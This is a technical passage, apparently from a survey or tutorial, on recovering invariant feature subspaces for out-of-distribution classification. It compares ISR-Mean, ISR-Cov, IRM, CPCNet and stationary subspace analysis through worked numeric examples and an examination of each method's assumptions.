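With finite data, sampling noise can hide the difference between two nearly equal variances. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a more robust version, which they also use in their experiments. It runs the first three steps on many pairs of environments, up to all E(E − 1)/2 of them, to get a d_c-dimensional subspace from each. It then combines these into one subspace by computing their *flag mean*.

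The flag mean is an average for subspaces. *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS* (2022) gives the same procedure that ISR-Multiclass uses to combine its classes, which is to place orthonormal bases for the subspaces side by side in one matrix and keep its leading left singular vectors. These vectors are the directions closest to the subspaces overall, as measured by the sum of squared cosines of the angles between a direction and each subspace. In *Finding the Subspace Mean or Median to Fit Your Need*, the source that ISR-Cov cites, Marrinan and colleagues (2014) note that the flag mean has an analytic solution, so it takes far less time to compute than averages that require an iterative search.

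Averaging the subspace estimates works well when every pair reveals a full-rank change, because all pairs then have the same invariant subspace and their estimates differ only by noise, which averaging reduces. According to *Chordal Averaging on Flag Manifolds and Its Applications* (2023), flag means also behave somewhat like medians, which makes them robust to outliers among the subspaces.

When a variance differs between only some environments, the outliers may be the pairs we need most. Suppose the running example has ten environments. The variance of z_1 is different in each, but the variance of z_2 is the same in nine of them. Of the 45 pairs, 36 do not include the tenth environment and so show no change in the variance of z_2. In each of these, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have eigenvalue zero, and the algorithm keeps one vector from the plane they span. If the eigenvalue routine returns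 (0, 0, 1) for all 36 pairs, the flag mean combines 36 copies of (0, 0, 1) with 9 copies of (1, 0, 0) and returns the spurious direction, (0, 0, 1).

Averaging resembles a majority vote, but one observed change is enough to show that a feature is spurious, however many pairs fail to reveal it. The learner should therefore keep the whole null space of each difference and take the intersection of these null spaces. The simplest way is to square the differences, add them up and find the null space of the sum, since

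vᵀ(Σ_pairs ΔΣ²)v = Σ_pairs ‖ΔΣv‖²

is zero only if v has eigenvalue zero in every pair. For the three pairs in the table, the sum is diag(0, 18, 18), whose null space is the invariant direction. Squaring matters because changes with opposite signs could otherwise cancel.

The flag mean can also recover the invariant direction if it is applied to the whole null spaces. Marrinan and colleagues show that it can average subspaces of different dimensions. With ten environments, the invariant direction (1, 0, 0) lies in all 45 null spaces and (0, 0, 1) lies in only 36, so the flag mean ranks the invariant direction first. The earlier calculation mistakenly cut each null space down to d_c dimensions before combining them.

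With intersections, the condition for recovery is that no nonzero vector q has the same S_e q in every environment. This also tells us how the number of environments depends on the kind of change. If each environment differs from environment 1 by a change of rank at most r, then E environments reveal at most r(E − 1) spurious directions, and recovery requires

E ≥ ⌈d_s/r⌉ + 1

A full-rank change has r = d_s, so two environments can suffice. If each new environment changes the variance of only one feature, r = 1 and the method needs d_s + 1 environments, the same as ISR-Mean.

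### The algorithm in Chen and colleagues' appendix

Chen and colleagues give a very similar algorithm in Appendix C of the second version of their paper, from November 2021. Wang and colleagues, who noticed it in the final stage of preparing their own paper, call it concurrent work.

The algorithm subtracts the class covariances of two environments and uses a singular value decomposition to find the d_s directions in which they differ. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the directions are ranked as in ISR-Cov. The algorithm then removes those directions from the class mean and class covariance, leaving μ′ and Σ′, and returns the weights Σ′†μ′. Here † denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is singular. In the running example, μ′ = (1, 0, 0) and Σ′ = diag(1, 0, 0), so the weights are (1, 0, 0). This closed-form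 formula replaces the ERM step of ISR-Cov.

The two algorithms differ more in their assumptions. Chen and colleagues let the spurious covariance be

S_e = S̄_e + G_eG_eᵀ

where S̄_e can be any bounded covariance matrix, even one that an adversary has chosen, and the entries of G_e are independent standard Gaussian variables. The random part rules out exact coincidences. The determinant of S_1 − S_2 is a polynomial in the entries of G_1 and G_2 that is not identically zero, so S_1 − S_2 has full rank with probability one. A change confined to z_1, like the one between environments 1 and 2 in the table, therefore has probability zero in this model.

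Theorem C.1 states that the algorithm returns the optimal invariant predictor. Its proof assumes that the difference of covariances spans the columns of B, which requires the full-rank condition. The proof also inverts a matrix that is invertible only if no nontrivial combination of the columns of A lies in the span of B. The paper assumes that the columns of A are linearly independent, which does not guarantee this, but an invertible mixing matrix does. If the full-rank condition and an invertible mixing matrix are added as assumptions, the theorem is correct for unlimited data.

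Neither set of assumptions implies the other, although Wang and colleagues describe this set as stricter than their own. Theorem 2 covers only spherical covariances, which have probability zero under the random model when there are two or more spurious features, while Theorem C.1 covers covariances of almost any shape. Neither theorem covers a change in only some of the features.

Chen and colleagues call their own algorithm "extremely brittle" and say that it cannot be extended to other settings. They recommend iterative feature matching instead, even though it needs a number of environments that grows with log d_s. One reason for the difference in the number of environments is that feature matching uses a weaker test. It looks for a set of features whose covariances *with each other* are the same in every environment of a group. ISR-Cov and the appendix algorithm require ΔΣv = 0, which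 means that the covariance of vᵀx with *every* input must stay the same.

In environments 2 and 3 of the table, for example, the feature x_2 + x_3 = z_c + z_1 + z_2 has class variance 6 and covariance 1 with x_1, so the pair (x_1, x_2 + x_3) has matching covariances. But ISR-Cov rejects x_2 + x_3 because its covariance with x_2 is 5 in environment 2 and 2 in environment 3. In general, when there are only two environments, up to half of the spurious dimensions can pass feature matching's covariance comparison, so feature matching needs further rounds with new environments.

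An invariant feature passes the stricter test only if its covariance with the spurious features stays the same across environments. This holds in these models because invariant and spurious features are independent given the label. If the covariance changed, ISR-Cov would reject the invariant feature, though feature matching could still accept it.

### A shared basis is not an invariant subspace

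*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) also compares covariances across environments, but looks for eigenvectors they share. It builds a neural network, CPCNet (first called CPCANet), around common principal component analysis, a classical technique that assumes several covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors but different eigenvalues. The network learns one set of perpendicular axes, and training penalizes any covariance between different axes within each environment. The network then uses an image's coordinates along these axes to determine how to rescale and shift its features before classifying the image.

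Axes that all environments share are not necessarily invariant in the sense of ISR. Suppose the input is (z_c, z_1, z_2), with the original spherical variances. The class covariances are diag(1, 1, 1) in environment 1 and diag(1, 4, 4) in environment 2. Both environments share all three coordinate axes, including those of z_1 and z_2. Only the eigenvalues show which axis is invariant, and CPCNet does not use them to discard anything. Expressing the features in a complete set of perpendicular axes only rotates them, which keeps the spurious information.

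The shared axes may not exist either. In the Gaussian model, class covariances with different spurious variances have common eigenvectors only if every column of A is orthogonal to every column of B. The running example violates this condition, but ISR-Cov still works on it. CPCNet also computes one covariance per environment instead of one per class, so shifts in the spurious means affect the covariance through the mmᵀ term.

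The evidence for CPCNet is empirical, and the paper's main text contains no theorem about invariant features or the number of environments. On the Iris flower data, which has three groups and four measurements, the network fitted common axes as well as the classical technique. Chen and Seghouane also tested it on four image benchmarks using ResNet-50, a standard network. Its average accuracy on unseen environments was 69.5%, against 68.7% for ERM. It did better than ERM on three of the benchmarks but worse on TerraIncognita, where its accuracy was 47.4% and ERM's was 49.0%. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from camera traps in four locations, so it is the closest of the four benchmarks to the problem of cows on a beach.

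*Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, July 2026), a follow-up, identifies a weakness in how CPCNet estimates covariances. Each training batch contains only 32 images per environment, so each environment's covariance has rank at most 31, while CPCNet works with 256 dimensions. The network can therefore estimate only part of the common subspace from each batch. The new version avoids covariances and learns the axes by maximizing the spread of the data along the leading ones. It averaged 69.2% with ResNet-50, slightly below the original, and 77.2% with the most accurate network they tried, compared with 76.6% for the original.

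## Mean shifts and variance shifts compared

IRM, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov each keep features for which some quantity is the same in every environment. Take a feature with mean m in the positive class, mean −m in the negative class, and variance s² in both. IRM requires the feature's best coefficient, 2m/s², to be constant. ISR-Mean requires m to be constant, and ISR-Cov requires both s² and the feature's covariance with every input to be constant.

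Unless m is zero, any two of m, s² and 2m/s² determine the third. In the spherical model, a purely spurious feature with a nonzero mean can therefore pass none, one or all three of the tests, but not exactly two.

The tests give different results in environments 1 and 2 of the running example. Let p be the unit vector proportional to (0.5, 2), which IRM accepts in these environments, and let q = (1, 1).

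| Feature | Class mean | Class variance | Best coefficient | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pᵀz_e | 0.49, then 1.94 | 1, then 4 | 0.97 in both | IRM |
| qᵀz_e = z_1 + z_2 | 2 in both | 2, then 8 | 2, then 0.5 | ISR-Mean |
| z_c | 1 in both | 1 in both | 2 in both | all three |

Because the variance is spherical, there is no spurious feature that only ISR-Cov keeps in these two environments. In environments 1 and 3, however, only ISR-Cov keeps z_1, because z_1 has variance 1 in both while its class mean changes from 2 to −1 and its best coefficient from 4 to −2.

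A classifier that relies on one of these features is safe only while the quantity that was constant in training stays constant. Suppose a learner trains on environments 1 and 2 using ISR-Mean, which keeps every direction with a constant class mean. The next table gives the error rates in two new environments, both with spurious variance 1.

| Method | Score | Error, spurious mean (5, −3) | Error, spurious mean (−6, 2) |
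|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 2z_c + 0.97pᵀz_e | 43.7% | 13.3% |
| ISR-Mean | 5z_c + 2z_1 + 2z_2 | 5.9% | 69.9% |
| ISR-Cov | 2z_c | 15.9% | 15.9% |

In the first new environment, z_1 + z_2 still has class mean 2, so ISR-Mean does well. In the second, the best coefficient on pᵀz_e is still 0.97, so IRM does well.

### Four kinds of spurious feature

In the next example, the learner directly observes one invariant feature and four spurious ones in three environments. Each spurious feature changes differently across the environments. The spurious features are independent given the label, but their variances can differ.

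| Feature | Class means | Class variances | Best coefficients | IRM | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1, mean shifts | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 6, 4 | removes | removes | keeps |
| z_2, variance shifts | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 2 | 2, 0.5, 1 | removes | keeps | removes |
| z_3, both shift | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | keeps | removes | removes |
| z_4, neither shifts | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | keeps | keeps | keeps |

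IRM keeps z_3 only because its mean and variance grow by the same factor. The IRM column also shows the result for each feature on its own. Three environments are too few to rule out every mixture of features, and some feasible IRM scores put weight on all four spurious features.

ISR-Mean needs all three environments here because two features shift in mean. The combination z_1 − 2z_3 has class mean −1 in both of the first two environments, so ISR-Mean would keep it if given only those two. ISR-Cov can remove z_2 and z_3 with any two of the three environments.

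No method that uses only means and covariances can detect z_4. A classifier trained on z_c and z_4 gives them equal weight and misclassifies 7.9% of examples. If a future environment reverses the mean of z_4, its error rate rises to 50%.

For Gaussian features, no other statistic would help either, but non-Gaussian features can also change in their higher moments. *Higher order stationary subspace analysis*, by Panknin, von Bünau and colleagues, constructed data whose mean and covariance stayed constant while higher moments changed. Stationary subspace analysis (SSA) using only the first two moments failed regardless of the number of epochs. A version that also used third and fourth moments came close to the right subspace in four dimensions with more than about ten epochs, but needed many more in six dimensions.

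### Assumptions and environment counts

The next table compares the conditions for each method in their corrected form. S_e is the spurious covariance matrix in environment e.

| Method | Assumption on spurious means | Assumption on spurious variances | Environments needed | Left in when the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, equal variances | Differences span all d_s dimensions | All equal | d_s + 1 | Spurious features for which one classifier is optimal everywhere |
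| IRM, unequal variances | In general position, jointly with the variances | In general position, jointly with the means | d_s + 2 | The same |
| ISR-Mean | Differences span all d_s dimensions | None | d_s + 1 | Spurious features with a constant class mean |
| ISR-Cov, spherical covariance | None | At least two environments differ | 2 | All spurious features |
| ISR-Cov, general covariance | None | No nonzero vector b has the same S_e b everywhere | At least ⌈d_s/r⌉ + 1, if changes have rank at most r | Spurious features whose covariance with every input is constant |

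ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov need different numbers of environments because adding a second environment yields one vector of mean differences for ISR-Mean but a matrix of covariance differences for ISR-Cov. A spurious feature bᵀz_e passes ISR-Mean's test if bᵀ(μ_1 − μ_2) = 0, which is one equation in the d_s entries of b. It passes ISR-Cov's test if (S_1 − S_2)b = 0, which is d_s equations. With ten spurious dimensions, nine remain after two environments under ISR-Mean, while there may be none left under ISR-Cov.

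In the spherical model, however, only one number in the covariance changes, σ_e², whereas μ_e can change in d_s separate directions. ISR-Cov still gets more information from the change in σ_e² than a change in μ_e provides, because the model assumes that σ_e² affects every spurious direction equally.

### Is two environments a weaker demand?

ISR-Cov arguably requires less than ISR-Mean. It needs only two environments, the fewest any method could use, and the spurious means can be anything. Even without the spherical assumption, almost any change to the full covariance matrix is enough. Real features also often change in variance when their mean changes. Suppose we code pasture as 1 and sand as 0. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the variance among cows is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the second.

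On the other view, ISR-Cov has the stricter requirement, because the variance along every spurious direction must change between a single pair of environments, whereas with ISR-Mean each new environment can reveal a different direction. Variance can also stay the same when the environments differ greatly. If 80% of cows stood on pasture in the first country and only 20% in the second, the variance would be 0.16 in both, and ISR-Cov would detect no change even though most cows were on grass in one country and on sand in the other.

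The Gaussian example in the Linear Unit-Tests, a standard set of synthetic tests, changes the spurious means but keeps σ_e at 0.1 in every environment. Wang and colleagues therefore had to create a variant in which σ_e ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 to test ISR-Cov.

Neither condition implies the other. Environments 1 and 2 of the running example satisfy only ISR-Cov's condition, and if all three environments had the same variance, they would satisfy only ISR-Mean's. ISR-Cov needs fewer environments, but its condition on each pair is stronger. Still, a learner with two environments and several spurious features may as well try ISR-Cov, since ISR-Mean cannot recover the invariant subspace from so few environments.

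### Using both moments

We can combine the methods by removing every direction in which either the class mean or the class covariance changes. Let C be the matrix that ISR-Mean decomposes, and define

K = C + Σ_pairs ΔΣ²

For any vector v,

vᵀKv = (variance of the class means along v) + Σ_pairs ‖ΔΣv‖²

Both terms are nonnegative, so v has eigenvalue zero only if it passes both tests. In the example with four spurious features, this leaves z_c and z_4.

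The combination can succeed where both methods fail separately. Take environments 1 and 2 of the running example with their original means, but let the spurious covariances be I and diag(4, 1). ISR-Cov cannot distinguish z_2 from an invariant feature, and ISR-Mean cannot distinguish z_1 + z_2 from one. But the class mean of z_2 goes from 0 to 2, and the variance of z_1 + z_2 goes from 2 to 5. The combined matrix K has rows

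(0, 0, 0), (0, 10, −1), (0, −1, 1)

and its only eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is the invariant direction, (1, 0, 0).

If covariance changes have rank at most r, each environment after the first can reveal up to r + 1 directions, one from the mean and r from the covariance. Recovery therefore requires

E ≥ ⌈d_s/(r + 1)⌉ + 1

which is ⌈d_s/2⌉ + 1 when each environment changes the variance of one feature. The price is that an invariant feature must now pass both tests, so a shift in either moment is enough to remove it.

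One can also test both moments using only covariances. Let T be the covariance of the positive examples pooled in equal numbers from all environments. T equals the average of the class covariances Σ_e plus C, because the spread between class means adds to the spread within environments. If Σ_e v = Tv for every e, then averaging this equation over the environments gives Cv = 0, so the class means along v are constant. The condition also implies that Σ_e v is the same in every environment.

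Versions of both approaches exist for time series. *Stationary subspace analysis based on second-order statistics* (Flumian, Matilainen and colleagues, 2021) reviews analytic SSA, which standardizes the data and then decomposes a matrix similar to K. Analytic SSA gives the covariance term half the weight of the mean term, a choice derived from an approximation to a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The weights affect the estimated null space only when the moments are noisy. The paper's own variance method compares the covariance of each time interval with the overall covariance, as in the test with T. It therefore also detected a series that shifted only in level, though the signal was much weaker than in the paper's mean method.

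### Counts from stationary subspace analysis

SSA compares both moments across epochs, but its identifiability theory uses a weaker covariance test than ISR-Cov. The theory asks that vᵀx have the same mean and variance in every epoch:

vᵀ(μ̂_i − μ̂_1) = 0 and vᵀ(Σ_i − Σ_1)v = 0

where μ̂_i and Σ_i are the mean and covariance of x in epoch i. Each new epoch thus adds one linear and one quadratic equation. *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* proves that, for generic moments, the stationary subspace is identifiable from

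(d_s + 1)/2 + 1

epochs, rounded up. With ten non-stationary dimensions, seven epochs are enough. In the corresponding classification problem, ISR-Mean needs eleven environments and ISR-Cov two.

Without the means, identification can require more epochs. Király and Larsen (2013), in *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning*, study covariance differences that are generic except that they vanish on the stationary subspace. Their Corollary 2.8 implies that, if these differences have high enough rank, identification requires more than 2d_s/(d_c + 1) epochs beyond the first. (Their Theorem 3.2 has d_c where the corollary has d_c + 1.) With ten non-stationary dimensions (d_s = 10), identification requires twelve epochs if there is one stationary dimension (d_c = 1) and six if there are four, because the quadratic equations must then hold throughout a larger subspace.

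*Geometry-aware stationary subspace analysis* notes that SSA's model allows the sources to be dependent, so SSA cannot rely on ISR-Cov's stronger equation, ΔΣv = 0.

To see the difference, take environments 2 and 3 of the running example, again with spurious covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4). The feature

x_2 − x_3 = z_c + z_1 − z_2

has class mean −1 and class variance 6 in both environments, so it passes SSA's test. ISR-Cov rejects it, as it rejected x_2 + x_3 in the same environments. Adding environment 1, where the feature's class mean is 3, lets SSA reject it as well.

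The generic counts do not apply to the spherical model, where SSA's weaker test can also succeed with two environments. For environments 1 and 2 of the original running example,

vᵀΔΣv = −3(v_2² + v_3²)

which is zero only for the invariant direction. All the spurious variances rise together, so no increase in one can cancel a decrease in another.

Flumian and colleagues assume that stationary and non-stationary sources are uncorrelated, so they can use the stronger test. In simulations, they mixed five stationary series with three non-stationary ones and divided the result into 2, 6 or 12 intervals. When only the variances changed, the mean method failed completely. When one series changed in mean, one in variance and one in autocorrelation, only a method that combined all three statistics recovered the subspaces properly, and it needed large samples.

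Every method, including those based on variance, performed worst with two intervals, partly because some of the simulated series changed gradually and a long interval averages over such changes. Environments that are separate sources don't necessarily have this problem, but a learner with more than two environments has good reason to use them all.

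## Assumptions both methods share

ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov make different assumptions about how the spurious features change, but both assume that the rest of the Gaussian model stays fixed. If another part of the model changes, one method may fail while the other still works, and only some failures can be detected from the training data.

### An invariant feature that shifts

Suppose z_c in the running example measures body size, and the cows in the third country belong to a larger breed. The class mean of z_c is then 1 in environments 1 and 2 but 2 in environment 3, and the class means of x become (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). The first coordinate now varies. The sum of the three coordinates does not, because it is 4 in every environment, so ISR-Mean returns (1, 1, 1). This vector extracts

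x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 2z_c + z_1 + z_2

which is partly spurious. If the negative class mirrors the positive one, a classifier that uses the sign of this feature errs on 5.1% of examples in environments 1 and 3 and on 12.4% in environment 2. In a test environment with the original cows, spurious mean (−2, −2) and spurious variance 1, it errs on 79.3%, while a classifier that used z_c would err on 15.9%.

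The learner cannot detect the shift in z_c from the eigenvalues of C. They are 1.48, 0.30 and 0 with the shift, and 1.91, 0.31 and 0 without it. Both sets match Theorem 1, which predicts two positive eigenvalues and one zero.

Any other three class means in general position would have produced the same pattern. The E centred class means have rank at most E − 1 whatever process generated them, so when E = d_s + 1, at least d_c eigenvalues are always zero. In three dimensions, for example, any three points lie on a plane. With exactly d_s + 1 environments, the class means that ISR-Mean uses are always consistent with the model, so the zero eigenvalue is no evidence for it.

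Testing the model on these means takes at least d_s + 2 environments. Suppose the learner adds a fourth, with spurious mean (0, 0) and the original cows. Its class mean is (1, 1, 0), whose coordinates sum to 2, so it does not lie on the plane through the other three. The eigenvalues become 1.11, 0.35 and 0.16. With unlimited data, the lack of a zero eigenvalue proves that some assumption fails. The published algorithm does not check for this and keeps the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvector is now roughly proportional to (1, 0.25, 0.06), which is much closer to the invariant direction than before but still gives weight to the spurious features.

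A wrong model can also pass the test. If the class mean of z_c always equalled 2 − (m_1 + m_2)/2, where m_1 and m_2 are the class means of z_1 and z_2, every environment would lie on the plane x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 4. The positive class means would then not reveal the shift, however many environments there were.

A learner with only three environments can still use data that ISR-Mean ignores. If the breed affects only the cows, and the camels' class mean of z_c stays at −1, the coordinates of the negative class means sum to −4, −4 and −2 in the three environments, which shows the problem. The class covariances also help because a shift in the mean of z_c doesn't change them, so ISR-Cov still returns (1, 0, 0) from environments 1 and 2. Since the two methods then disagree, at least one of their assumptions must be false.

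ISR-Cov needs the variance of z_c, rather than its mean, to be constant across environments. If that variance is 1 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2, the eigenvalues of ΔΣ are −4.30, −3 and −0.70. ISR-Cov keeps the eigenvector for −0.70, so the extracted feature is about 0.70z_c − 0.30z_1 and the error in environment 1 is 45%. Two environments are enough to show the failure here, because the difference between two covariance matrices can have full rank.

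### Weaker kinds of invariance

A feature can still be reliable for prediction when its class distribution changes. If the class mean and class variance of z_c both double, its best coefficient stays the same. IRM would therefore keep the feature, while ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov would both remove it.

*Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) reviews environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), a linear regression method that needs only this weaker kind of invariance. EILLS assumes that the expected target given a certain subset of the inputs is the same in every environment, while everything else about the joint distribution may vary. It penalizes dependence between the inputs and the prediction errors. Because EILLS selects from the inputs as they are, it does not deal with unknown mixing. Zhou and colleagues do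 study subspace recovery, and they define invariance through the relation between label and features, but their Gaussian theory also assumes that the distribution of the invariant part is fixed.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow even the relation between features and label to change, if the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test environment. In their main example, a feature X_1 influences the label differently in each environment. A second feature, X_2, depends on X_1 and the label in a way that never changes. Let g_1(x) and g_2(x) be the average of X_2 in classes 1 and 2 when X_1 = x, and let p be the probability of class 1 given X_1 = x in the test environment. Then

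E[X_2 | X_1 = x] = g_1(x)p + g_2(x)(1 − p)

The labelled training data provide g_1 and g_2, and the unlabelled test inputs provide the left-hand side, so the learner can solve for p whenever g_1(x) and g_2(x) differ. For example, if g_1(x) is 3, g_2(x) is 1 and the test average is 2.5, then p is 0.75.

This approach needs only a conditional mean to stay fixed, and the distribution of X_1 given the label can change freely. Goddard and Xiang found that their classifier outperformed the baselines they tried, both in simulations and on data from a light tunnel, an optical device built for controlled interventions. But the method works with observed variables, so if the inputs are unknown mixtures of those variables, a learner would first have to separate them.

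### Correlation between invariant and spurious features

In the Gaussian model, z_c and z_e are independent given the label. ISR-Mean does not use this assumption, because correlations between them do not affect the class means. ISR-Cov needs a weaker condition, that the within-class covariance K_e between z_c and z_e is the same in both environments. K_e adds the terms AK_eBᵀ + BK_eᵀAᵀ to the class covariance of x, and these cancel in ΔΣ when K_e does not change.

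A changing one does. In one country, large cows might graze on open pasture while small ones stay near the barn, and in another country size and pasture might be unrelated. Suppose the covariance between z_c and z_1 is higher by δ in environment 1 of the running example than in environment 2. Then ΔΣ has rows

(0, δ, 0), (δ, 2δ − 3, 0), (0, 0, −3)

and determinant 3δ². For any nonzero δ the matrix has full rank, so no direction has eigenvalue zero, even though the distribution of z_c itself is the same in both environments. (In a model with more invariant than spurious features, some invariant directions would survive.)

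With δ = 0.5, the eigenvalue closest to zero is 0.12, and its eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24, 0). ISR-Cov therefore extracts 1.24z_c + 0.24z_1. If the covariance is 0.5 in environment 1, the resulting classifier misclassifies 10.6% of examples there, and 28.8% if the spurious mean changes sign. For small δ, the eigenvector tilts by about δ divided by the change in spurious variance, so ISR-Cov is most vulnerable when that change is small.

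One repair is to use the weaker test from stationary subspace analysis, which requires only vᵀΔΣv = 0. The invariant direction (1, 0, 0) passes this test for every δ because the variance of z_c does not change, but other directions also pass. For example, with δ = 0.5 and no covariance in environment 2, the vector (2, 1, 0) extracts 3z_c + z_1, which has class variance 13 in both environments.

Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi (2019), in *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes*, work out how large a subspace can pass. For a single symmetric matrix such as ΔΣ, the largest subspace on which the covariance of the projected data does not change has dimension

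d_0 + min(d_+, d_−)

where d_0, d_+ and d_− are the numbers of zero, positive and negative eigenvalues. In the example this gives 0 + min(1, 2) = 1. The dimension is right, but infinitely many lines satisfy the condition.

Testing directions one at a time is also not enough. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with three uncorrelated series whose variances are 2 + s, 3 − s and 1 + s, where s changes over time. The sum of the first two has constant variance 5, and the sum of the last two has constant variance 4. But the covariance between these two sums is 3 − s, so the pair is not stationary.

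More environments remove the ambiguity. One invariant and two spurious features require three covariance differences, and hence four environments, by Király and Larsen's count for generic differences. Comparing class means can reduce that number. In the example, 3z_c + z_1 has class mean 5 in environment 1 and 3 in environment 2, so these two environments are enough to reject it.

### Nonlinear mixing

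Suppose the latent features of the running example are unchanged but the input is

x = (z_c + z_1², z_1, z_2)

This mixing is invertible, since z_c = x_1 − x_2², but no linear function of x extracts z_c. The class mean of z_1² is its squared mean plus its variance, so the class means of x are (6, 2, 0), (5, 0, 2) and (3, −1, 1). ISR-Mean finds that (4, −5, −3) has eigenvalue zero and returns that vector, which extracts a mixture of all the latent features. For environments 1 and 2, ΔΣ has rows

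(−14, 4, 0), (4, −3, 0), (0, 0, −3)

and no zero eigenvalue. ISR-Cov keeps a vector proportional to (1, 3.07, 0), which puts most of its weight on z_1.

If the learner guessed the form of the mixing, it could add x_2² as a fourth input. The invariant feature would then be linear in the inputs. The spurious features would be z_1, z_2 and z_1², so ISR-Mean would need a fourth environment. ISR-Cov could still succeed with environments 1 and 2.

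Wang and colleagues say that ISR cannot be applied directly to images and text because the data are too nonlinear, so they apply it to the features in a hidden layer of a trained neural network. Their theorems still hold if those features are a fixed linear function of the latent features, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a strong negative result about IRM with nonlinear mixing, Theorem 6.1. They construct a featurizer that outputs only z_c when the spurious features are close to those of some training environment, and outputs both z_c and z_e everywhere else. The classifier on top is the one ERM would choose. In the simplified version of the theorem, every σ_e² is 1. For any ε > 1, define

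p_ε = exp(−d_s min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

The constructed predictor agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on all but a fraction p_ε of the training data, and its IRMv1 penalty is of order p_ε². With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, p_ε is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so no realistic training set would contain an example on which the two predictors disagree.

The predictor behaves differently in a new environment. If the new spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_s away from every training mean and its mirror image, for some δ > 0, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but a fraction

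q = 2E exp(−δ²)/(√π δ)

of the test data. With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.05%, and the required distance corresponds to a typical shift of 4.2 standard deviations per feature. If the training environments are also similar enough and the test environment reverses their correlations strongly enough, the error exceeds 97.5% minus q.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend this result to several alternatives to IRM, but no one has proved it for ISR. The proof covers objectives that combine a nonlinear featurizer's training loss with a penalty, whereas ISR uses a linear projection and no penalty. The construction is still a reason for caution when applying ISR to a neural network's features. If the network had learned such a featurizer, the class means and covariances of its features would barely differ between training environments, leaving ISR almost nothing to detect.

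### Mixing that changes or loses information

Even linear mixing causes problems if it differs between environments. Suppose the camera in environment 3 doubles the contribution of z_c, so that A is (2, 2, 0) there. The class mean is then (2, 1, 1), as it was with the larger breed, and ISR-Mean again returns (1, 1, 1). This time ISR-Cov can also fail if it uses environment 3, because z_c contributes four times as much to the covariance there.

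The mixing must also preserve enough information for an invariant direction to exist. None would exist if the input were only (z_c + z_1, z_2), because the columns of B would then span the whole input space.

Measurement noise is less of a problem. Noise with mean zero and a fixed covariance doesn't change the class means and adds the same matrix to every class covariance, so both methods find the same directions as they would without noise. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) uses a linear model with such noise, more inputs than latent features, and no class labels. In its two-environment version, equal spurious variances are a degenerate case, as they are for ISR-Cov.

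### Shifts that did not occur in training

The guarantees in Theorems 1 and 2 hold for spurious shifts of any size, but only if every feature that stayed fixed in training also stays fixed afterwards. If all the training photographs came from the same model of camera, ISR will keep features that depend on the camera. If a new camera then adds 1 to z_c in every picture, the optimal invariant predictor misclassifies 2.3% of positive examples and 50% of negative ones, an average of 26.1%.

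Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can reveal some of these shifts. Under the model, the projected data have the same distribution in every environment, with mean 0 and variance 2 in the running example. The new camera raises the mean to 1, so the learner can detect the offset and subtract it. If the class means of z_c instead swap signs and the classes are balanced, the distribution of the unlabelled data stays the same, so the learner cannot detect the shift from these data, even though the error rises to 84.1%.

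A more varied set of training environments reduces the risk. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, then taking the median over features. If the median is small, they recommend collecting data from more diverse environments rather than more data from similar ones. In one of their synthetic tests, raising the diversity parameter from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of feature selection from 20% to 100%. But the median can be large even if the correlations for nearly half of the features never vary in training, and any of those correlations might change in a future environment.

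### Class proportions

Changes in class proportions do not alter the recovered subspace. They affect only the bias of the final classifier, which the learner can correct using unlabelled inputs from the new environment. In the running example, the mean of z_c over both classes is 2η − 1, so a mean of 0.8 in the new environment implies η = 0.9. Goddard and Xiang's equation is the same, except that it is conditioned on X_1.

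A camera that added 0.8 to every picture would produce the same mean as the change in proportions, but we can distinguish the two by the variance, which is 1.36 if the proportions changed and 2 if the camera did.

### Wrong environment labels

Suppose the environments are equally large, and a clerical error replaces the environment labels of a random fraction ρ of the examples with random ones. Each environment's measured class mean is then a weighted average of its true class mean, with weight 1 − ρ, and the class mean over all environments, with weight ρ. This multiplies the differences between environments by 1 − ρ and the eigenvalues of C by (1 − ρ)², but leaves the eigenvectors the same. With ρ = 0.5, the positive eigenvalues in the running example fall from 1.91 and 0.31 to 0.48 and 0.08. ISR-Mean would still find the invariant direction given unlimited data, but in a real sample, smaller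 eigenvalues are harder to distinguish from noise.

Random errors also blur the covariance differences, but the invariant directions still have eigenvalue zero in ΔΣ because mixing environments within a class changes neither the distribution of z_c nor its independence from z_e.

Environment labels that depend on the invariant features are more harmful. Splitting the positive examples into two environments at z_c = 1 would give z_c class means of 1.80 and 0.20, so ISR-Mean would treat z_c as spurious. This can happen whenever researchers construct environments from the inputs, for example by clustering.

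*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking that the labels of constructed environments share at least 0.05 nats of mutual information with at least one individual feature, because an invariance penalty has nothing to act on if the labels carry no information about the inputs. ISR also needs informative labels, but this check does not show whether the information concerns spurious or invariant features. This limitation matters for datasets such as MetroPT-3, one of the paper's benchmarks, whose environments come from a PCA-based partition.

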